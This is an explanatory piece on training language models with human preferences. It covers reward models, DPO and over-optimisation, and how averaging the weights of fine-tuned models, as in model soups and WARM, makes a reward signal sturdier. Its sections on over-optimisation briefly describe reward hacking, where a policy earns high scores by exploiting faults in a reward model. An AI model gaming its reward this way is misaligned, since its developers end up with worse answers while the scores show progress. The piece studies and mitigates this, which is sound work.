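# Weight Averaging and Model Merging for Aligning Language Models

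## Preference training, over-optimisation and weight averaging

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one by taking the mean of each parameter across the networks. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The networks must share an architecture, so that each parameter in one has a counterpart in all the others. Merging is the broader term for any combination of several models' parameters, and plain averaging is its simplest form.

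Developers of language models rarely fine-tune a model just once. They try several learning rates and versions of the data, which produces a family of closely related copies, and normally keep one. Averaging the copies instead gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them and is often better. Developers use this method in preference training, where they train a model to give answers people prefer. Preference training is prone to a characteristic failure called over-optimisation, and averaging is one of the remedies.

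### The stages of training

A training run begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

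Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers, again by predicting the next token. The classic example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the labelling and used roughly 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The resulting SFT model has learned to imitate good answers, but this training doesn't show it which of two acceptable answers is better.

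That information comes from rankings. Labellers read several answers to the same prompt and put them in order (InstructGPT's labellers saw between four and nine at a time), and each ordering breaks up into pairs with a winner and a loser. Developers then train a reward model, usually the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score of the answer. The standard loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

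$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the reward model $r$ gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points the loss drops to 0.13, and if it trails by two points the loss is 2.13. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, observe, this constrains only relative scores. Adding ten to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

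The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would drag the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

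The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that keeps these probabilities has a KL divergence of zero, and one that changes them to 90% and 10% has a KL divergence of about 0.37. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The best policy under this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so if the two answers score 1 and 0, the better one gets a probability of 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.25$.

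That formula for the best policy is also the way into direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They turned the formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward comes out as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the extra term cancels as soon as one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Putting this into the reward model's loss gives

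$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The reference model's probabilities are the denominators of both ratios in the DPO loss. The loss has no explicit KL term; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the constraint enters implicitly through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model's, rises by more than the rejected answer's. Changing the reference model therefore changes the training signal on every pair. When the SFT model that produced the answers is not available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a substitute on the preferred answers.

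Lambert places preference training between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Liu and colleagues point out that such checkers mostly need problems with a known answer or a clear specification. For tone, helpfulness and most open-ended writing, developers still depend on a learned approximation of human judgement.

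### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure carefully what happens when a policy is trained hard against one. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the pairs and held back the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

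The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, levelled off and then fell, so that late in training the policy was getting worse while the only number a real developer would have seen was still improving. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n \text{ sampling}, \qquad R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

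where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy, and best-of-$n$ sampling means drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Under the best-of-$n$ formula the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone by $d = a/b$. A developer who goes twice as far as the best stopping point is back where the policy started.

Runs with different KL penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. The penalty only made the gold score settle sooner, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be very sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ determines where on the curve a run ends up, and a higher gold score at the same KL divergence requires a better reward signal.

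Collecting more preference data appears to raise the achievable true reward only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. $K$ should then grow with $\log M$, because a smaller budget leaves some of the data's benefit unused and a larger one invites over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the ceiling by only about 40%. They tested the dependence on $M$ with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main experiment, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is unsettled, but growth is slow in both cases. These tests selected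 or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

The ceiling applies however the reward model is fitted, so averaging several reward models trained on the same comparisons could bring the result closer to the ceiling but could not raise it. However, the theory assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another. A pre-trained reward model generalises between similar answers, so the ceiling is probably higher in practice.

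DPO can also over-optimise, although it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of $\beta$. The win rate, here the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint, performance often peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data. Because this can happen without a separate reward model, it helps to distinguish over-optimisation from reward hacking, though many authors use the terms interchangeably. Over-optimisation occurs whenever continued training against an imperfect preference signal makes the answers worse by an independent measure. Reward hacking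 is the form of it in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting faults in a reward model.

Much over-optimisation occurs because reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy away from the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, which the SFT model typically wrote. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will score longer answers higher without limit, even when the extra text adds nothing.

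Preference labels are also noisy. *WARM* (weight averaged reward models; Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) describes labellers who are tired or misunderstand the task and fall back on simple cues such as bullet points and politeness. As evidence, it cites the 72.6% agreement rate between InstructGPT's labellers, which it calls low. The paper that first reported the figure, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, calls it "quite high". Labellers choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If one answer in each pair were truly better and all pairs were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller picked the better answer about 84% of the time, so roughly one label in six would be wrong. This estimate is crude, because real pairs vary in difficulty and some disagreement is a matter of taste.

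Drift and noise probably do different kinds of damage. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. Noise with the same variance as the true reward halves the gain. This kind of noise cannot make the expected true reward fall as the proxy score rises, and they expect drift to be the main cause of the fall. Removing only this noise would therefore make the true reward rise faster but would not prevent its later decline.

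### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) defines weight averaging as the element-wise arithmetic mean of the models' parameters. For example, averaging two networks with weights (1, 4) and (3, 2) gives a network with weights (2, 3). When the models were fine-tuned separately from the same starting point, their average is called a model soup.

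A prediction ensemble runs all of the same models and averages their outputs instead of their weights. Suppose each of the tiny networks multiplies its input by its first weight and then by its second. On an input of 1 they output 4 and 6, so the ensemble outputs 5, while the averaged network outputs 2 × 3 = 6. The two methods are certain to agree only where the output is linear in the weights. A language model's output is not, so an averaged network is not guaranteed to work at all. Averaging fine-tuned copies of one model usually does work because of a property called linear mode connectivity, which means that models on the straight line between two sets of weights perform about as well as the two endpoints, or better.

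Averaging weights is appealing mostly because it saves memory and computation when scoring answers, which reinforcement learning does continually. An ensemble of ten reward models needs ten times the memory and computation of a single model, while the averaged model needs no more than a single model. Averaging doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, since all ten models must still be fine-tuned, although a developer who was searching over learning rates anyway will already have done those runs.

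Google DeepMind has used averaging in models it has released. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists improved versions of WARM and of WARP, a method that averages policies, among the techniques in the model's reinforcement learning phase. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar post-training approach, which suggests that the practice continues.

Developers can average weights at three points in the pipeline. They can average several reward models into the one that scores the policy's answers. They can use averaging to make the reference model, either by merging several SFT models before preference training starts or by blending the policy's weights into the reference model during training, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues do in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024). They can also average the trained policies. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*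 (2024) reports that Meta's developers merged models from experiments with different data and settings after reward modelling, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO.

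## When fine-tuned models can be averaged, and how to choose them

Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a useless network, even when both are accurate. One reason is that a network's output is not linear in its weights. Another is that the neurons in a layer are interchangeable. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of its input. The first neuron multiplies the input by 1 and the second by −1, each replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the two results. Swapping the neurons changes the order of the weights but not the function. Averaging the original and swapped networks gives both neurons an input weight of zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

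*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* gives the number of equivalent neuron orderings as $(n!)^L$ for a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons, which is about 13 trillion for two layers of ten. Nothing makes two separate training runs arrive at the same ordering.

### Why a shared start works

Two models trained from the same random starting weights can still average poorly. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of each of several randomly initialised image classifiers on the same data in different orders. They measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two trained networks. Except in one small network for handwritten digits, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. When the copies shared the first part of training, the rise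 in error disappeared once that part covered about 3% of training for a small network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and 20% for a larger one on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of image.

Pre-training provides a shared starting point of this kind. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pairs of networks from the same pre-trained weights on photographs, drawings and chest X-rays, and found no drop in performance when interpolating between the weights of a pair. Performance did drop for pairs trained from scratch, even when both networks started from the same random weights. On photographs, the Euclidean distance between the weights was 193 for the fine-tuned pair and 815 for the pair trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, so distance is probably only part of the explanation.

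The usual account is that pre-training has already given each neuron a role, and fine-tuning moves the weights too little to reshuffle the roles. The survey also gives a bound on the damage. If $c$ is the largest curvature of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, then

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{c}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

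so halving the distance between two models cuts the worst case to a quarter.

Linear mode connectivity names the good case. In the WARM paper, Ramé and colleagues write it as an inequality that should hold for every mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_1+\lambda\theta_2\big) \ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_2)$$

A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. If two reward models have accuracies of 76.0% and 76.4%, the model made by averaging their weights must reach at least 76.2%. Frankle and colleagues' original test was looser. It compared the highest error on the line between the two models with their mean error and allowed a rise of up to two points, so an averaged model with 74.5% accuracy would have passed despite being worse than both originals. Meeting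 the stricter condition still doesn't guarantee that the averaged model beats the better of the two.

Researchers can sometimes merge independently trained networks by first reordering the neurons of one to match the other. According to *BUMP* (2026), Ainsworth and colleagues used this method in 2023 to remove the loss barrier between networks. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies learned matching to language models. Copies fine-tuned from one SFT model don't need this step.

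### Model soups

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, relied on linear mode connectivity to make use of the models that a search over hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) normally discards. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model pre-trained on images and captions, 72 times on ImageNet, randomly choosing the learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and data augmentation for each run. They held back about 2% of the training images for selecting models.

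The simplest recipe, the uniform soup, averages all the models. The greedy soup chooses among them:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on the held-out data and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average the next model on the list with all the models already in the soup, giving each the same weight.
4. Keep the new model if the average is at least as accurate on the held-out data as the soup was without it. Otherwise discard it.
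5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list runs out.

Building a greedy soup takes no further training. The soup can't do worse than the best single model on the held-out data, because the procedure starts with that model and rejects any change that lowers performance. It kept five of the 72 CLIP models. Wortsman and colleagues then tested the soup on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, which have the same kinds of object in different forms, such as sketches.

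| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Prediction ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup gained about 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points on the shifted sets, and came close to the ensemble with a small fraction of the compute at inference. The uniform soup fell below the best single model on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues found that uniform soups won only when every ingredient was accurate, and they attribute most of the failures to high learning rates. Yet the uniform soup was the best of the four on the shifted sets. Selecting models on data that resembles the training data can therefore discard some that would have helped on other data. This matters for reward models because reinforcement learning keeps giving them unfamiliar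 answers to score.

The gains are smaller when the single models are already very good. With 58 fine-tunings of a much larger image model, the greedy soup kept 14 and raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.72% to 90.94%, and accuracy on the shifted sets from 84.38% to 85.02%. Gains on text were also modest, in experiments that Wortsman and colleagues describe as preliminary. They fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and T5, 32 times for each of four classification tasks. The soup raised T5 from 78.3% to 79.1% on one task, and did not improve BERT on two of the four.

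### Why averaging weights resembles averaging predictions

A first-order Taylor expansion explains why a soup behaves so much like an ensemble. Let $\bar\theta$ be the mean of $M$ sets of weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. If each model is close to the mean, its output is approximately

$$f(\theta_m) \approx f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_m-\bar\theta)$$

Averaging this over all the models gives the ensemble's output on the left. On the right, the second term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero, leaving $f(\bar\theta)$, the output of the soup. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance between the models.

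The two tiny networks from the previous section have weights (1, 4) and (3, 2). Their ensemble outputs 5 and the network with their averaged weights outputs 6, a gap of 1. If both networks move halfway towards their mean, to (1.5, 3.5) and (2.5, 2.5), the ensemble outputs 5.75 and the weight-averaged network still outputs 6. Halving the distance between the networks here reduces the gap from 1 to 0.25.

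An ensemble is useful because it cancels the errors that differ from one model to another, and a soup inherits this. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make the claim exact for squared error. The expected error of an average of $M$ models is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + O(\Delta^2)$$

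Here the variance measures how much one model's prediction changes from run to run, the covariance measures how much the predictions of two runs vary together, and $\Delta$ is the largest distance of any model from the mean. Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5. Averaging ten models reduces the sum of the two middle terms from 1 to 0.55, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5.

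This explains the larger gains on shifted data, since runs that agree on familiar inputs tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones. But averaging doesn't reduce bias. Ramé and colleagues demonstrate this with images of digits whose colour predicts the label during training but misleads at test time. Every run learned to rely on colour, and averaging didn't help. Similarly, if a set of reward models have all learned to favour longer answers, their average will favour them too.

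Wortsman and colleagues found that soups don't share ensembles' better calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. A developer who wants to use the spread of scores between reward models as a warning of unfamiliar input also has to keep the separate models, because a soup outputs only one score.

### Diversity against closeness

The error formula involves a trade-off. Models that make different mistakes have low covariance, but models that differ a lot tend to be far apart, which increases the last term and makes the approximation break down. The best models to average make different mistakes but are still close enough for averaging to work.

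Ramé and colleagues compared averages of up to 60 image classifiers, each from a separate run, with averages of up to 60 checkpoints (saved copies) from one good run. The two performed equally well with few models, but averaging across separate runs worked better as the number of models grew. When the hyperparameters varied too widely, or when the runs began with different final layers, the average could perform worse than the individual models in it. They recommend starting all runs from the same weights and varying the hyperparameters only mildly.

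In preference training, the main sources of diversity are the order of the data, the learning rate, the dropout probability (the share of neurons randomly switched off at each training step) and the starting checkpoint. WARM varies all four, and starts its reward models from different points in one SFT run. In one test it used learning rates of $10^{-4}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$, which is a mild range.

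Changing only the data order between training runs may not make models different enough for averaging to help. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports averaging up to four models that differed only in random seed, for an encoder that outputs decisions instead of text. Two seeds disagreed on 9.5% of test decisions, yet no soup measurably improved accuracy. The test set of 743 items was too small to detect a gain of under one percentage point. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes three training runs of a one-billion-parameter language model, which started from one checkpoint and used different data orders and learning-rate settings. Their uniform soup beat each run on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The theory suggests that varying the learning rate contributed to the better result, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to it.

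Training noise has a similar sweet spot. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, summarise it as

$$\frac{\text{learning rate}}{\text{batch size}\times(1-\text{momentum})}$$

where the batch size is the number of examples per update and momentum is the fraction of the previous update that carries over. The benefit of merging rose with this quantity, peaked and then fell. For image classifiers with a single-model accuracy of about 75%, a learning rate of 0.2 gave a median gain of 1.2 points from merging, while 0.01 gave 0.2 points. A two-layer language model trained on children's stories also merged better at higher learning rates.

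Zhang and colleagues' result comes from models trained from scratch on a single dataset. It seems to conflict with *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026), where every merge of fine-tuned ResNet-18 image experts collapsed at a learning rate of 0.01. But the settings differ, and a learning rate that is too low in the first makes merges collapse in the second, so a developer has to test the rate in their own setting.

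### When merging language models fails

Most recent work on merging failures concerns combining specialists that learned different tasks, which is harder than combining models in preference training. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned each of eight language models separately on eight text-classification tasks, then merged the eight specialists from each model. Plain averaging lost between 14% and 29% of the specialists' accuracy on average, but the losses varied widely between tasks. For one model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.5% on one task and from 78.9% to 19.7% on another.

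Cao and colleagues tested five merging methods, four of which gave broadly similar results. The fifth, DARE, which drops random parts of each model's changes, did far worse than plain averaging on most models. Their conclusion that the choice of tasks matters and the merging method hardly does is therefore too strong.

Researchers disagree on whether some fine-tuned changes are inherently easier to merge. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, taught a small Llama model individual facts, one per fine-tuned copy, and merged each copy with random others. Facts that the original model already nearly knew survived best, while the size of the weight changes barely predicted survival. They conclude that mergeability depends on the change itself, not on its partners. Their main evidence is that the most mergeable changes survived alongside any partner, but they had selected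 those changes for surviving every earlier merge. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, find that success depends on both the method and the partner task. Their most consistent predictor was gradient alignment, meaning how far the two tasks push the weights in the same direction.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, propose a score for predicting which merges will be destructive. They compute it from the task vectors, the differences between each model's weights and the base model's. The score is $c\sqrt{I/K}$, where $K$ is the number of models, $I$ is the variance of these differences across the models, averaged over all weights, and $c$ is the factor by which the merge scales the average change. Computing it requires no test data and takes minutes on an ordinary processor. A threshold on the score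 caught five of seven destructive merges and wrongly flagged none of the fifteen harmless ones. The researchers then predicted the outcomes of fourteen more merges before evaluating them and got twelve right.

The most severe failure they study in detail comes from merging two Qwen2.5 specialists, one for mathematics and one for code. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models scored 84.4% and 81.8%, but their plain merge scored 22.0%. A popular way to measure conflict is to count the weights that the models changed in opposite directions, but this count predicted in the wrong direction.

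The score also rose with longer training, roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens. A higher learning rate pushed one pair of specialists past the threshold even though each improved on its own subject. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) likewise found that long fine-tuning hurts most merging methods, but not plain averaging. In its image experiments, accuracy after averaging peaked at 1,024 training steps and held at 2,048.

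Copies of an SFT model trained on the same preference data should be much easier to merge than a math model and a coding model, because they learn the same task, usually with small learning rates. A long or aggressive training run could still move one copy's weights far from the others.

A complete failure is easy to recognise because accuracy falls to chance, which for a reward model is 50% of pairs. Partial failures can be harder to detect. *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) reports that existing merging methods can greatly increase repetition in long outputs, often to nearly 100%, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. *LED-Merging* (2025) describes merged models that reach the right answer and then repeat it many times. A test that checks only the final answer would mark these outputs as correct.

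### Checks before using a merge

These checks cost little compared with the training runs, and they catch the failures above.

- Confirm that the models have the same architecture and come from the same pre-trained weights. Any new layer needs a common start too. For reward models, Ramé and colleagues first train the new last layer with the rest of the network frozen, then use it to begin every run.
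- Take two of the models and measure accuracy along the line between them, in steps of 0.1. A dip in the middle means that they shouldn't be averaged. A curve that peaks at one end means that the other model adds nothing.
- Use enough held-out data to see the gain. On 1,000 pairs, the accuracy of a reward model that is right 76% of the time has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gains from averaging two reward models in WARM were under one point, and the test set had 92,000 pairs. Comparing both models on the same pairs reduces the noise, but a few hundred pairs will rarely settle the matter.
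- Reject weak ingredients, either with the greedy procedure or by dropping the clearly bad runs and averaging the rest. Report the final accuracy on data that played no part in the selection, because a greedy soup always looks at least as good as its best member on the data that chose it.
- If the merged model writes text, generate long answers and read some of them.

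## How to build a weight-averaged reward model

In WARM, which Ramé and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, a developer trains several ordinary reward models, averages their weights and uses the averaged model, instead of any one of them, to guide reinforcement learning. The method needs no new loss function or new kind of data.

### The procedure

Ramé and colleagues worked with summaries of Reddit posts and used reward models of about one billion parameters. The settings in parentheses are theirs.

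1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on example answers and save checkpoints along the way (12,000 steps, with checkpoints at steps 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000).
2. Add a new last layer that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. Freeze everything else and train this layer alone on the preference pairs. Researchers call this linear probing.
3. Train $M$ full reward models on the same preference pairs. Each run starts from one of the SFT checkpoints plus the probed layer, and has its own data order, learning rate and dropout probability (ten runs of 10,000 steps, with learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $4\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ and dropout of 5% or 10%).
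4. Rank the models by accuracy on held-out pairs and drop the weak ones.
5. Average the parameters $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$ of the models that remain:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

6. Use this one model to score the policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

The runs in step 3 never exchange information, so they can go on separate machines. A KL penalty tuned for a single reward model will probably be too strong in step 6. When Ramé and colleagues tried three penalty strengths, the best one for the averaged model was weaker than the best one for a single reward model. With the averaged model, the policy could move further from the SFT model before its answers got worse.

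### Training the scoring layer first

If the new last layer starts from random weights and the whole network trains at once, the lower layers adapt early on to a last layer that hasn't yet learned anything useful. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) shows that full fine-tuning can be less accurate than training the last layer alone when the test data differ strongly from the training data. Training the last layer first and then the whole network gave better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

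Averaging adds a second reason to use linear probing, because it depends on the runs staying close to each other, and they drift apart when each distorts the lower layers in its own way. In slides on the method, Ramé and colleagues report that averaging consistently matched or beat a prediction ensemble except when they skipped linear probing.

### Starting from several SFT checkpoints

Ramé and colleagues call the use of several checkpoints Baklava, after the diamond-shaped pastry, because the training paths spread out from one pre-trained model and meet again in the average. The checkpoints have specialised in summarising to different degrees, so the reward models trained from them are more varied. An earlier method created variety by first fine-tuning copies of the model on different auxiliary tasks, which takes extra data and training runs, whereas Baklava needs only the disk space to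 store the checkpoints.

The original model soups began every run from identical weights. Baklava requires only shared pre-training, though its starting checkpoints all come from one short SFT run. A checkpoint taken too early in that run would drastically reduce the reward model's accuracy.

### How many models, and which

Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models and compared five orders for adding them to the average: from best to worst, from worst to best, the best one followed by the others at random, and two random orders. Adding them from best to worst worked reliably. Averaging all ten delayed reward hacking compared with averaging the best six, but did not raise peak performance, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate.

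The error formula from the previous section also suggests averaging only a few models. In that section's example, the sum of the two middle terms falls from 1 to 0.75 with two models, 0.58 with six and 0.55 with ten. Most of the benefit comes from the first few models, while every added model takes more compute to train. Six is a sensible starting point, though the evidence for it comes from one task and one family of models.

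The ranking depends on good held-out data. Ramé and colleagues ranked their models on summaries that other language models had written, some of them after reinforcement learning, so the test data resembled what a reward model scores in use. Few developers will have 92,000 labelled pairs of that kind, and those who rank on pairs like the training data risk dropping useful models, as with the greedy soup. Even with the better data, the ranking was imperfect, and in one experiment the second-ranked reward model picked better summaries than the first.

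Averaging several checkpoints saved from one reward-model run would take much less compute than training several models. Ramé and colleagues report this as a negative result in the conference version of their paper, because early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones were too similar to one another. They show results for only one pair of checkpoints, from steps 8,000 and 10,000 of one run, so the evidence doesn't rule out a better schedule. It agrees with the earlier image experiments, which also favoured separate runs.

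The members should also give scores on a similar scale. If a network's output is the product of two layers, multiplying the weights in both layers by $\sqrt5$ makes every score five times as large without changing which answer wins. But in an average with an unscaled network, the scaled one counts five times as much. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found a real case of this when they averaged a pre-trained image model with a fine-tuned copy. On one difficult test set, the copy was right 37% of the time with an average confidence above 70%. The plain average reached 63.0% accuracy over five shifted test sets. Shrinking the copy's weights before averaging raised this to 64.1%, although they picked the amount separately for each test set.

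Reward models that come from one SFT model probably differ much less than this. A developer can check by comparing the models' average reward gaps between preferred and rejected answers.

### Why an average is not quite an ensemble

When the members are close together, an averaged reward model gives nearly the same scores as a prediction ensemble. Ramé and colleagues argue that the small difference favours averaging, and use a toy model to explain why.

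In the toy model an answer has several features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it covers the main point of the post. Let $y$ be $1$ for a good answer and $-1$ for a bad one. Feature $j$ has its own direction $z_j$, and it appears in the input as $x_j \approx y\,z_j$. The reward model has two layers. The lower layer either picks up feature $j$, in which case $f_j = 1$, or ignores it, in which case $f_j = 0$. The upper layer multiplies whatever comes through by a weight vector $\omega$. As Lin and colleagues proved for this kind of model with unlimited training data, the best upper layer is $\omega = \sum_j f_j z_j$, so it uses exactly the features that the lower layer picked up. The score is then

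$$r(x) = \Big(\sum_j f_j z_j\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j f_j x_j\Big) \approx y\sum_j f_j^2\,|z_j|^2 = y\sum_j f_j\,|z_j|^2$$

The products of two different features vanish because their directions are at right angles. The last step holds because $f_j$ is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing.

Now suppose that each run picks up feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. An ensemble averages the finished scores, and over many runs the average of $f_j$ is $p_j$. Weight averaging instead takes the mean of each layer separately and multiplies the two means afterwards, so $p_j$ enters twice:

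$$r_{\text{ensemble}}(x) \approx y\sum_j p_j\,|z_j|^2 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{average}}(x) \approx y\sum_j p_j^2\,|z_j|^2$$

A run that ignores a feature dilutes it once in the ensemble and twice in the weight-averaged model. If 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another, equally strong one, the ensemble gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5. The weight-averaged model gives them 0.81 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20.

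These figures assume infinitely many runs, but the effect starts with two models and grows gradually as more are added. With $M$ independent runs, the expected weight of a feature in the average is $p^2 + p(1-p)/M$, which gives the following.

| Models averaged | Weight at $p = 0.9$ | Weight at $p = 0.2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.120 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.067 | 12.4 |
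| 10 | 0.819 | 0.056 | 14.6 |
| No limit | 0.810 | 0.040 | 20.3 |

The ensemble's ratio stays at 4.5 throughout.

This matters for noisy labels. Suppose a tired labeller marks the worse of two summaries as the better one. To fit that pair, a reward model has to rely on some accidental detail of the text, and that detail tends to differ between runs. Each detail then has a low $p$, and averaging nearly removes it. Ramé and colleagues use this to explain why, when they swapped a quarter of the training labels, the averaged model fitted the swapped labels less than the ensemble did. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a score that depends on fewer accidental details should change more smoothly between similar answers, which makes it easier for a policy to learn from, but they did not measure smoothness directly.

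### How far the argument holds for a language model

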